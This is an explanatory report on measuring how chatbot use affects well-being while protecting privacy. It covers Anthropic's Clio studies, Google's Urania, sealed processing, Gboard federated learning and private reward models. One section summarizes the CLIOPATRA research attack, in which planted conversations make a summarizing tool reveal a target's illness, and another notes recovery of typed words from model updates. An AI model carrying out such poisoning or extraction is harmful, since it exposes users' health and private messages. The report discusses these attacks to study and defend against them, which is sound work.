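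Anthropic has already followed some users over time. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, examines how people's well-being relates to their use of Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage data. People rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Time spent on Claude was barely related to these ratings, but people who used AI deliberately tended to give higher ones.

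*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that only the rating for capability changed significantly over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. It fell three times as much among people aged 18 to 24. No single transcript would reveal such a slow change, but everyone in the survey used Claude, so it is unclear whether Claude caused it. The second round also included only 28 percent of the original group, a smaller share than in any of the trials described earlier. If people who felt less capable were less likely to answer again, the true decline was larger.

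### Outside researchers and unreadable errors

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with its tool. The groups were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and research labs at Stanford and Oxford. Each study used roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers and gave the groups only counts and cluster descriptions. According to its account of the pilot, Anthropic could review the groups' work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but couldn't block unwelcome findings.

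The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that had real consequences for others or results that were hard to undo. The Oxford group studied how people felt while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These are associations within single conversations, so they don't show whether warmth improved users' moods or cheerful users received warmer replies.

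The main difficulty was checking the results. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody is allowed to read the conversations to find out. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by revising their questions for weeks. Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review after every revision by the outside groups, so it had them practice on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected a wording error.

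Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes some typical errors in using a model to analyze conversations. If the model is asked to name a problem in every conversation and can't answer "none", it will name one every time. Cluster descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. The flattery figures in the guidance study came from a dedicated classifier, so this warning applies less to them, but outsiders still can't check its individual judgments.

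Anthropic gave the cluster descriptions to specialists at Imperial College London for a privacy audit, along with a document listing the risks it wanted to prevent. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They couldn't identify any users, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic says this doesn't expose a person or a small group, but it plans to require many more users per cluster in future.

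The audit is good evidence about one set of published summaries, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic studied the same people repeatedly. Anthropic argues, in part, that combining its studies reveals little about any individual because each study draws a new random sample from a different period. It says it would reconsider this if it supported longitudinal research. A well-being study is longitudinal by definition, so it would lose some of the protection that new samples provide.

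### Private details in a summary

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that summaries from this kind of tool can expose an individual. In its scenario, an attacker knows the target's age, gender and one or more symptoms, and can add conversations to the data before the tool analyzes them. Carefully designed conversations can make a summary include the target's illness.

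The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They mixed medical conversations about 100 invented patients into public chats. When Claude models ran the tool on a sample of about 1,000 conversations, the researchers inferred the illness of 39 percent of the targets, knowing only one symptom of each. An attacker who guessed without the summaries would have been right 22 percent of the time.

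A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when a summary seemed to contain one. It answered for fewer patients, but with Claude models it was always right. The attack became harder as the sample grew. With 100,000 conversations, it exposed only 2 percent of the patients, even though the attacker knew five symptoms for each. It again made no mistakes. Across four families of models, the researchers obtained 163 summaries that revealed a patient's illness, and the automated privacy check flagged none of them.

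When the researchers reported the general risk, Anthropic acknowledged it, questioned how feasible the attack would be and described protections it was exploring. In its appendix, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone they know, might learn the details in advance, and that the Imperial College audit didn't consider this.

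Random sampling provides a lot of protection in a one-time study. If, for example, a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and the company samples 250,000 from one week, each conversation has a 1 in 2,800 chance of being included. But a study that followed people's well-being would return to the same participants in every round, so an attacker who knew that someone had joined would also know that the sample included them.

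In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted conceded that Anthropic might not need stronger protection in practice, partly because it wasn't sharing the data publicly. That argument weakened in August, when the company published the cluster descriptions from its pilot. Ted's broader criticism is that Anthropic presented the design as safe in itself without defining the attackers it could withstand. In the experiments, a Google system with a formal privacy guarantee resisted the attack better but produced less useful summaries.

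### Simulated users

Anthropic's invented scenarios can teach a model how to respond within a conversation, but some failures develop over months. Researchers have tried to study these failures with simulated users. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated how a chatbot with memory supports people after a mental-health crisis, without putting real people at risk.

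The researchers began with chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months and a median of 364 sessions. A language model condensed the histories into facts about each person's life. The researchers then varied tone of voice and knowledge of health to turn the 22 people into 1,584 personas. Another model played each persona through 60 sessions with the chatbot. In most of the simulations, the persona had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation for each persona and type of crisis, including one without the crisis for comparison, which gave 14,256 simulations.

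Language models then judged the chatbot's advice by criteria that the team had developed with mental-health professionals. Advice counted as premature if, for example, the chatbot suggested long-term plans to someone who still needed help calming down. In the period after a crisis, 7.4 percent of the turns containing advice were premature, compared with 2.3 percent in calm parts of the same conversations. Omissions were much more common than openly unhelpful behavior, which occurred in about 2 percent of sessions. After an anxiety crisis that the user didn't bring up again, 83 percent of the relevant sessions lacked support that clinicians would expect, such as following up or planning next steps.

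A test of single replies would have missed much of this. The simulations also let the team change a persona's tone of voice while keeping the person and the crisis the same, which is impossible with real people. When the persona sounded upset, the chatbot gave less advice but timed it slightly better.

The evidence is narrower than the number of simulations suggests. Each of the 22 donors accounts for 648 simulations, and simulating the same people more times reveals little about how other people differ. Reviewers judged 88 percent of both the simulated and the real messages to be consistent with the persona, so the model seems to imitate people's style well. But when the team checked the facts that the model had extracted from the histories, only 84 percent were faithful to the original conversations.

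This approach lets a developer observe fewer people, but it requires a great deal of data from them. Min and colleagues warn that chat histories can still identify people after names are removed, and that a persona may preserve recognizable parts of someone's life. If a developer made hundreds of personas from one donor and shared them, each would carry that risk. Anthropic's artificial scenarios are probably safer in this respect because they imitate patterns found across many conversations instead of particular lives.

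Neither kind of simulation can replace outcome data. Min and colleagues didn't measure well-being, and they recommend simulations for studying what an AI system would do, not what a person would do. When a persona in their study returned to its crisis, the software chose at random whether it was recovering, stalled, torn between hope and hopelessness, or pretending to be fine. The chatbot's earlier advice didn't affect that choice, so good advice couldn't lead to a better recovery. To make the simulated recovery depend realistically on the advice, a developer would need evidence of how advice affects real people, which means following some of them over time.

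## Google's systems for private statistics on AI use

Google Research has built two systems for analyzing sensitive text that put a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one record. Urania, like Anthropic's Clio, summarizes what people use a chatbot for. Provably Private Insights counts the topics of recordings from people's phones and is designed to keep the transcripts hidden even from Google. Both add random noise to the numbers behind their results. Neither system measures well-being, but the same mathematics applies to well-being scores, so a developer can calculate how much accuracy it would lose by adding such noise.

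### How differential privacy works

Suppose an analyst runs the same study twice, once with one person's data and once without it. Differential privacy requires enough randomness in the study that every possible result is almost equally likely both times. Someone who sees the result therefore can't be confident that the person's data was included, let alone what it contained.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomized analysis, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

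Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. With δ = 0, adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is 1.04 for ε = 0.04, 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. δ (delta) allows for rare results that break this limit, so it should be tiny, such as one in 100,000.

For example, an insurer might think there is a 10 percent chance that a customer took part in a survey of people with depression. If the researchers publish their results with ε = 1, the customer's own data can raise that estimate to at most 23 percent.

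The simplest way to protect an average is the Laplace mechanism. Suppose n people each report a well-being score between 0 and 1, and everyone knows n. Here it is easier to compare datasets in which one person's score differs. Changing one score moves the average by at most Δ = 1/n, which is the average's sensitivity. The server then publishes

average + Z, where Z is random noise with density (ε / 2Δ) · e^(−ε|z| / Δ).

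Smaller amounts of noise are more likely. If one person's score changes, the true average shifts by at most Δ, so the likelihood of any published number changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 · Δ / ε, so halving ε doubles it. The noise also halves when the number of people doubles, because Δ is inversely proportional to that number.

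*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains two further properties that larger systems rely on. Post-processing means that anyone can analyze a private result further, or have a language model rewrite it, without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original data. Composition means that privacy losses add up. Two analyses of the same people with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2, so a developer that has promised people a total ε of 1 must divide it among everything it publishes about them.

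The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The woman who asked an assistant whether to leave her partner may have had 30 conversations about him. If each conversation is a record and ε is 1, the limit for all 30 together is ε = 30. Her conversations could then change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 10 trillion, which is no protection in practice. To protect her as a person, the developer has to treat her whole history as one record and limit how much of it can affect the statistics. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, notes that protecting whole users often gives the most meaningful guarantee. A well-being study needs user-level protection because it collects many records from each person.

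### Summaries written from keywords

Urania starts much as Clio does, by summarizing each conversation and turning the summary into numbers. The remaining steps are different:

1. A private clustering algorithm finds the centers of groups of similar conversations, with enough noise that no single conversation can move a center much. Each conversation then joins the nearest center.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
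3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five relevant keywords from a prepared list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions to leave out personal details. Urania protects privacy even if a model ignores such instructions and picks a revealing keyword for one conversation, because that choice can change the keyword's count by only one, and the noise added to the count hides a difference that small.

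Liu and colleagues compared Urania with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Anthropic's tool, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each total in the table is the sum of the budgets for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
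| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even at the "high privacy" setting, a result can be up to 148 times as likely when a given conversation is included as when it is left out, and Urania missed almost all of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest, partly because the noise put some cluster centers where there were no conversations. The first cut to the privacy budget, from 17 to 14, removed only 11 percent of the clusters but reduced topic coverage by 36 percent. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

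Language models acting as judges preferred Urania's summaries to Simple-Clio's 62 to 70 percent of the time. But both systems scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 when a judge rated the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

The evidence on privacy is better. Urania resisted Annamalai and colleagues' attack much better than Clio did, even with a very loose ε of 25, though not reliably at 50.

Urania is poorly suited to precise questions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could answer detailed questions about a set of conversations using only what each private system had published. With Urania's summaries at ε = 1, the model got 3 to 6 percent right. On real conversations, a privacy budget ten times larger hardly helped, so the main problem there was probably the summary format rather than the noise. With output from the team's own system, also called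 SHIP, the model got 63 to 71 percent right at ε = 1. SHIP starts from the analyst's questions, sorts conversations into relevant categories, and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. The test favored SHIP because the team had built it for this kind of question.

Stating the questions in advance also fits data minimization better than open-ended clustering. But when Chen and colleagues used SHIP to find the order in which topics came up within a conversation, it failed to recover the longer sequences even at ε = 10, because each complete sequence is rare even when its topics are common. A record of a person's well-being over several months is also a long sequence, and hardly anyone else will have the same one.

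Several of Urania's creators have since developed a replacement. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Urania's quality falls rapidly at small ε. The replacement drops keywords whose noisy counts are too low, has a language model propose topics from the rest, and then repeats the process within each topic. With a smaller ε, its topics become broader rather than incoherent. If no keywords remain, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, and an analyst could mistake a sensible-looking list for a finding about users.

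### Urania on Gemini conversations

Google has also used Urania on its own chatbot, Gemini. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images. The total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than in the original tests. But that limit is for a single conversation, so it rises to ε = 1 for someone with 25 conversations in the data and to ε = 10 for someone with 250.

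The team described about 800 clusters of conversations and excluded those with fewer than 50. As with Anthropic's tool, nobody could check the model's classifications against the conversations, and the team treats its results as approximate. The team also couldn't see whether a user later started another conversation on the same topic. This matters little for a study of image editing, but a study of well-being has to establish whether someone who was miserable felt better months later.

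Extending the guarantee to whole users is difficult. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that one user's conversations can influence both the clustering and the statistics of several clusters. A developer would therefore have to cap each user's total contribution across these steps, which would require knowing which conversations belong to the same user.

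Urania limits what Google's published results reveal, but Google still holds the conversations. Users have to trust the company to keep those conversations secure, add the noise correctly and publish nothing else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the risks of central collection. A thief, a court or an employee with access to the stored conversations would get the original text, with no noise added.

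### Sealed processing for phone recordings

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarizes speech. Its developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google now counts these topics without giving its staff access to the transcripts.

The system relies on trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor. The processor encrypts their memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and prevents the operator from altering the program inside. It also produces cryptographic proof of which program is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain the process:

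1. The phone selects a transcript from a user who has turned on a setting named "Improve for everyone". It checks that the program in charge of the encryption keys runs in a trusted execution environment and appears in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and uploads it with a policy that lists which programs may process it and how much privacy budget they may use.
3. The key program releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in trusted execution environments.
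4. Inside, a small Google language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns the transcript to a topic. The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next.
5. Another program limits how much each upload can add to the counts, totals them and adds noise. Only the noisy counts leave the sealed environment.

Rare topics don't appear in the results. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a recording about an encounter with aliens. The system would not release that topic as a category.

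The key program also tracks how often Google has used each upload, to enforce the privacy budget. If Google restarted the system to erase this record, it would also destroy the keys and could no longer read the data.

Google has published the code for the privacy-relevant parts. Outsiders can compile it and check that the result matches the program in the public log. This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy, which users simply have to trust. But the proof only shows which program is running, so someone still has to read the code and judge whether it does what Google claims.

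Users must also trust the maker of the processor, which is AMD in Recorder's case. Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer is independent of Google and doesn't collude with it. Their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Google sets expiry dates for the keys, but outsiders can't verify that it deletes the data on time. As of June 2026, according to Tandon, the system ran only on ordinary processors and handled up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, so it couldn't run the larger language models that a subtle question about well-being might need.

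Google's descriptions also differ on whom the guarantee protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder statistics as having "user-level" privacy with ε = 1, but Cheu and colleagues state that the system treats each upload as a separate record. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes a single upload.

Google plans to support other units of privacy protection, such as everything a user uploads in a week. Each upload would carry an encrypted identifier that programs inside the sealed environment could use to group one person's data. Stronger protection for a person therefore requires linking that person's records, though only where Google's staff can't see them.

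### The cost of weekly well-being scores

Suppose 10,000 users of a well-being mode each report a score between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even without privacy protection, the average has a sampling error of 0.25 / √10,000 = 0.0025, because these are only some of the mode's users.

If a trusted server computes the average and adds Laplace noise with ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 / 10,000, or about 0.00014. That is a small fraction of the sampling error, so adding it barely reduces the accuracy of the average.

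Without a trusted server, each device has to add noise before it sends the score. One person's score can change by a full point, so each device needs noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, which is larger than the whole scale. Averaging over 10,000 people reduces it to 0.014, a hundred times the server's noise. To bring the total error back to 0.0025, the developer would need

10,000 × (0.25² + 2) / 0.25² = 330,000 users,

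or 33 times as many. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe the same dilemma. Without special hardware or cryptography, a developer must either add excessive noise on each device or ask users to trust the company. A trusted execution environment allows the smaller amount of noise without requiring users to trust the company's staff.

A trial comparing two finished models needs 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is 0.025 on this scale. If the server adds the noise, the noise in the comparison would be only 0.0013, which is small enough for a trial of that size. If each device adds noise instead, the trial would need about 52,000 people per group.

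If the developer publishes an average every week and divides a yearly budget of ε = 1 equally among the releases, each release gets 1/52 of the budget. The noise is then 52 times larger than for a single yearly release, or about 0.007 for all 10,000 users and 0.7 for a fixed group of 100. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller group's weekly figures would be useless.

One remedy is to use Gaussian noise and treat the 52 averages as one list. A person can change each average by 1/n, but this moves the list as a whole by only √52 / n in ordinary geometric distance. Kalinin, Najar and colleagues (2026), in *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy*, give a standard formula for the noise, which in this case is

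(√52 / n) · √( 2 ln(1.25 / δ) ) / ε.

With δ at one in 100,000, this roughly halves the weekly noise. Kalinin and colleagues reduce the error further by correlating the noise in successive releases, but they estimate a running average of all the data so far rather than a separate figure for each week.

The table shows the noise under a total budget of ε = 1 for the year, assuming the developer publishes nothing else about the same people.

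| What the server publishes | Noise for 10,000 people | Noise for a fixed group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One average for the year | 0.00014 | 0.014 |
| Four quarterly averages | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 52 weekly averages, Gaussian noise | 0.0035 | 0.35 |
| 52 weekly averages, equal shares of ε | 0.0074 | 0.74 |
| Sampling error, for comparison | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

Publishing once a year works well for both groups. Each person's average for the year still lies between 0 and 1, so the server needs to add no more noise than for a single survey. However, the developer may not discover a harmful update until months after releasing it.

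The developer could also ask different people each week. With 10,000 people spread over 52 weeks, about 192 would answer each week. Because each person answers only once, every weekly average can use the full ε = 1. The noise is 0.0074, the same as with 52 equal shares, but the sampling error rises to 0.018. The developer collects 10,000 answers instead of 520,000 and builds up no history of anyone. This would work well for detecting a general decline, but it can't show how any individual changes.

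### Harm in small groups

The noise that differential privacy adds to hide individuals also hides small groups. Suppose the 100 people are heavy users whose average score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a severe drop. With weekly noise of 0.74, the published figure could easily be −0.3 or 1.1. Reducing the noise to 0.05 would require a group of about 1,500 people if the privacy budget were divided equally, or about 700 with Gaussian noise.

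A yearly average over 100 people would reveal the drop if it lasted, since the noise would be only 0.014. The noise would be 0.14 for ten people and 1.4 for one. Better algorithms can let a developer study smaller groups, but they can't clearly show that a particular user was harmed, because the definition forbids results that are much more likely with one user's data than without it.

The rules that remove rare categories have a similar effect. If only a few people talk to a chatbot about a dangerous delusion, the keyword for it may never pass the threshold. Analysts who see only the published summaries would not know it was missing.

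Limits on individual contributions could also leave the heaviest users underrepresented. When an analyst doesn't set a limit, Google's system estimates one at around the 83rd percentile and cuts back the records that exceed it. This currently applies to single uploads. If Google applied the same rule to a person's whole history, roughly the most active sixth of users could have part of their data left out. In OpenAI's logs, emotional use of ChatGPT was concentrated in a small minority, so the heaviest users may be the people a well-being study most needs to understand.

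A developer that wants to find rare, serious harm therefore needs more than private statistics. It also needs users who agree to let researchers see their individual answers, or a way for users to report harm directly. Either method reveals more about those users than a noisy average would.

### Necessity and consent

Differential privacy limits what others can infer about a participant from published results, but it does not require the developer to need the data. A company could ask millions of people about their sex lives every week, publish one very noisy average a year and satisfy the definition. Data minimization would also require the company to show that it needed the answers.

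A study can also affect people who never joined it. If private statistics show that users who chat for hours every night tend to be depressed, an insurer could apply that finding to any heavy user, including someone who refused to take part. The guarantee allows this because the finding would be almost the same without any one participant.

Consent is especially difficult with Provably Private Insights because analysts can change the question after users upload their transcripts. The policy attached to a transcript fixes the approved programs and the privacy budget, but not the instructions to the language model. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as a strength, since the noise protects users whatever the question is. But someone who turned on "Improve for everyone" to help Google count business meetings may not have agreed to let a model judge whether they sounded frustrated. Google could fix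 this by including the question in the policy, but it would then have to collect new data for each new question.

Another problem is that users talk about other people. If the woman and her partner both use the assistant and discuss each other, removing all of her data still leaves what he typed about her. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that limiting contributions is more complicated when one example belongs to several people. To apply such a limit, a developer would first have to work out whom each conversation is about, which means examining the private text more closely.

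Both of Google's systems publish only counts and summaries, which are not enough to train a reward model on individual replies. A developer would have to add noise during training to protect the people whose data is used for training.

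## Google's keyboard and training on data that stays on the phone

Google adds noise when it trains the models behind Gboard, its phone keyboard. Gboard suggests the next word, corrects typos and completes phrases, and it learns partly from what people type, including their private messages. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gboard was one of the first Google products to use federated learning, in which phones compute model updates from their own data and send only those updates to a server. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model that learned from user data used both federated learning and differential privacy. Google has published enough detail to estimate how well the same combination would work for a well-being objective.

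### One round of training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than twenty of these models. They are tiny, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google first trained them on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones. Each round on phones has five steps:

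1. The server picks at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered network. A timer keeps each phone from taking part again for two to six days.
2. Each phone downloads the current model and trains it on what its owner has typed. The phone's update is the list of resulting changes to the parameters.
3. The phone limits the size of its update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the size exceeds a limit C, the phone scales every change down until the size equals C.
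4. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise with a standard deviation of z · C to each number in the total, and divides by the number of phones. Google set the noise multiplier z to 7.
5. The server adjusts the model using the noisy average and starts the next round.

Without the limit in step 3, one unusual phone could shift the model by more than the noise can hide. Google also correlates the noise between rounds, so less of it builds up in the model.

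### What a raw update reveals

Sending model updates instead of messages doesn't keep the messages private. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model and accurately recovered the words a user had typed, as well as their order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone didn't prevent this.

A model update can leak the text it was trained on. Suppose a simple model has one number per word, and a higher number makes that word more likely. Training on a message raises the numbers for the words in it and lowers the others. Anyone who compares the model before and after can often tell which words the message contained.

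A reward model can leak just as directly. Suppose it turns a conversation into a list of numbers φ and predicts the person's later well-being y as w · φ, where w is a list of weights. One step of ordinary training changes the weights in proportion to

(y − w · φ) φ.

This update is the conversation's numerical summary multiplied by how much better or worse the person fared than the model predicted, so it contains most of the information in a record linking the conversation to how the person fared.

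Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of many updates without seeing any single one. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 17, one phone sends 3 + 17 = 20 and the other sends 5 − 17 = −12. Neither number reveals the update behind it, but they add up to 8, the same total as the original updates.

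A total can also expose one person's data, for example if only that person has typed an unusual name, so the noise is still necessary. In the 2023 system, Google's server added the noise, and users had to trust Google to do this. Google used secure aggregation for only two of the models described by Xu and colleagues, and the technique slowed training noticeably.

Earlier versions of secure aggregation also required phones to stay online while they exchanged several messages with the server. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a new version in which each phone submits its data in a single message. Google is using this version for statistics about Android's safety features.

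### Why the crowd has to be large

As with averages of well-being scores, the noise matters less as more phones take part. With C = 1 and z = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter. In the average, the standard deviation is 0.01 for 100 phones and 0.0001 for 10,000.

For Gboard's British English model, C was 5, z was 7 and each round had at least 6,500 phones, so the noise per parameter was about 5 × 7 / 6,500 = 0.0054. Because every parameter gets noise, the total noise in a model with 2.4 million parameters, measured the same way as an update, is about 0.0054 × √2,400,000 = 8.3, while the average update can't be larger than 5. Training still works because the phones' updates, unlike the noise, tend to point the same way round after round.

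The total size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. With the same settings, it would be about 240 for a model with two billion of them and 0.24 for one with 2,000. A well-being reward model trained on phones should therefore have as few trainable parameters as possible.

### Privacy budgets and accuracy

Google reports its budgets as ρ, from a variant of differential privacy that makes it easier to add up privacy losses over many rounds. A standard formula converts ρ into an upper limit on the more familiar ε:

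ε ≤ ρ + 2 √( ρ · ln(1/δ) ).

The table uses this formula with δ at one in ten billion. More exact methods give slightly lower values.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | ρ | ε | Accuracy vs. previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 930 | 4 | 0.48 | 7.1 | +12.5% |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 15 | +7.8% |
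| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.9 | +0.3% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 5.0 | +0.15% |

The German and European Portuguese models replaced much simpler ones based on word counts, which explains their large gains. The other two were about as accurate as the neural networks they replaced, which Google had trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy therefore reduced accuracy only a little here, though training on public text first may have made up for some of the loss.

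Each guarantee covers everything one phone contributes, so if a person has only one phone, it covers everything they contribute. The guarantees are moderate, though. Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes ε = 10 as reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 as strong. None of the four models comes close to 1, and the one with the smallest population of phones is well above 10. When there are fewer phones, the server has to use each one more often, and each use raises ε.

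### Training on sealed servers

In Google's newest system, the data no longer stays on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes how phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to trusted execution environments, where all the training happens. As with the Recorder app, a public log lets outsiders check the programs involved. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it introduced in 2024 based on people's control over their data rather than where the computation happens.

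The new system reaches more people. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days contributed. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at times when few others were. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally.

It also improves privacy, because a server that already has all the uploads can space out each phone's contributions. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the server had used each phone's data at most three times, compared with eight in the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, the best new model matched the previous one on typing speed and on how often people changed words. Its ρ was 0.215, down from 0.641 for the previous model. Google describes this as a privacy budget three times smaller, but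 by the formula above ε falls only from 8.3 to 4.7.

Training took three weeks instead of two months, but the largest model trained this way so far has only 10 million parameters. Google can see on its servers which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side-channel weaknesses in sealed processors, and recommend combining those processors with cryptography so that one failure doesn't expose the data.

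### Private training of larger models

A company can also clip and add noise when it trains on its own servers. In private gradient training, known as DP-SGD, the server computes how each training example would change the model, limits the size of that change and adds noise to the total for the batch. This hides the contribution of a single example among the others, rather than that of a single phone.

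In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a one-billion-parameter Google language model from scratch. Each batch contained about 518,000 text sequences, and training ran on 2,048 specialized chips. The privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2, and the team found no sign that the model had memorized its training text.

VaultGemma answered 11 percent of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factuality scores of 43 percent for VaultGemma and 52 percent for Gemma 3 when the models wrote about AI. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

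VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than to all of a person's data, so it would be much weaker for someone whose chats filled many sequences.

An assistant's developer could start from an existing model and use private training only for the data it adds. Google has done this with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software. But preference data has proved difficult. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied private gradient training to a three-billion-parameter model, using 161,000 pairs of replies labeled with the one people preferred. Even with a loose ε of 16, the model picked the preferred reply only 55 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when trained without privacy and 50 percent for guessing.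 Private training also took six times as long.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, got better results by training far fewer parameters. They froze a two-billion-parameter model and privately trained only a small layer on top of it, called a head, which scores replies. With 32,000 pairs, it picked the preferred reply 59 percent of the time at ε = 0.5 and 60 percent at ε = 2. Two methods that privately trained the assistant itself reached only 52 to 53 percent on a similar measure. Cho and Sun then used the head to choose among replies from an unchanged public model, without any further loss of privacy.

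Other researchers have tried federated training on preferences. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a model to predict different groups' preferences without pooling their data, and report slightly better alignment scores than with centralized training. In *APPA* (2026), each participant in the training is a country or demographic group. That keeps data away from the central server, but individuals still have to trust whoever holds their group's data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead generates artificial preference data under a privacy guarantee.

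All of this work uses people's preferences among answers, and none of it trains on how anyone fared later.

### A well-being reward model on the phone

A developer could combine Gboard's method with Cho and Sun's small head. Suppose a frozen language model turns each conversation into about 2,000 numbers φ, and a head with as many weights w predicts the person's later well-being. Training would then work like this:

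1. The phone keeps a copy of the conversation. Six months later it asks the follow-up question and stores the answer.
2. The phone computes its update from φ and the answer, limits the update's size and sends it through secure aggregation.
3. The server adds noise to the total and adjusts the head.
4. When the head is ready, the developer uses it to score replies in artificial conversations and trains the assistant on those scores. This step uses no further privacy budget.

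The developer would receive only noisy totals, and the linked record would never leave the phone. Google has already done something like step 4. Xu and Zhang explain that training large language models on phones strains the system, so Google used small models trained on phones to choose which artificial examples to weight most heavily when training Gboard's larger proofreading model.

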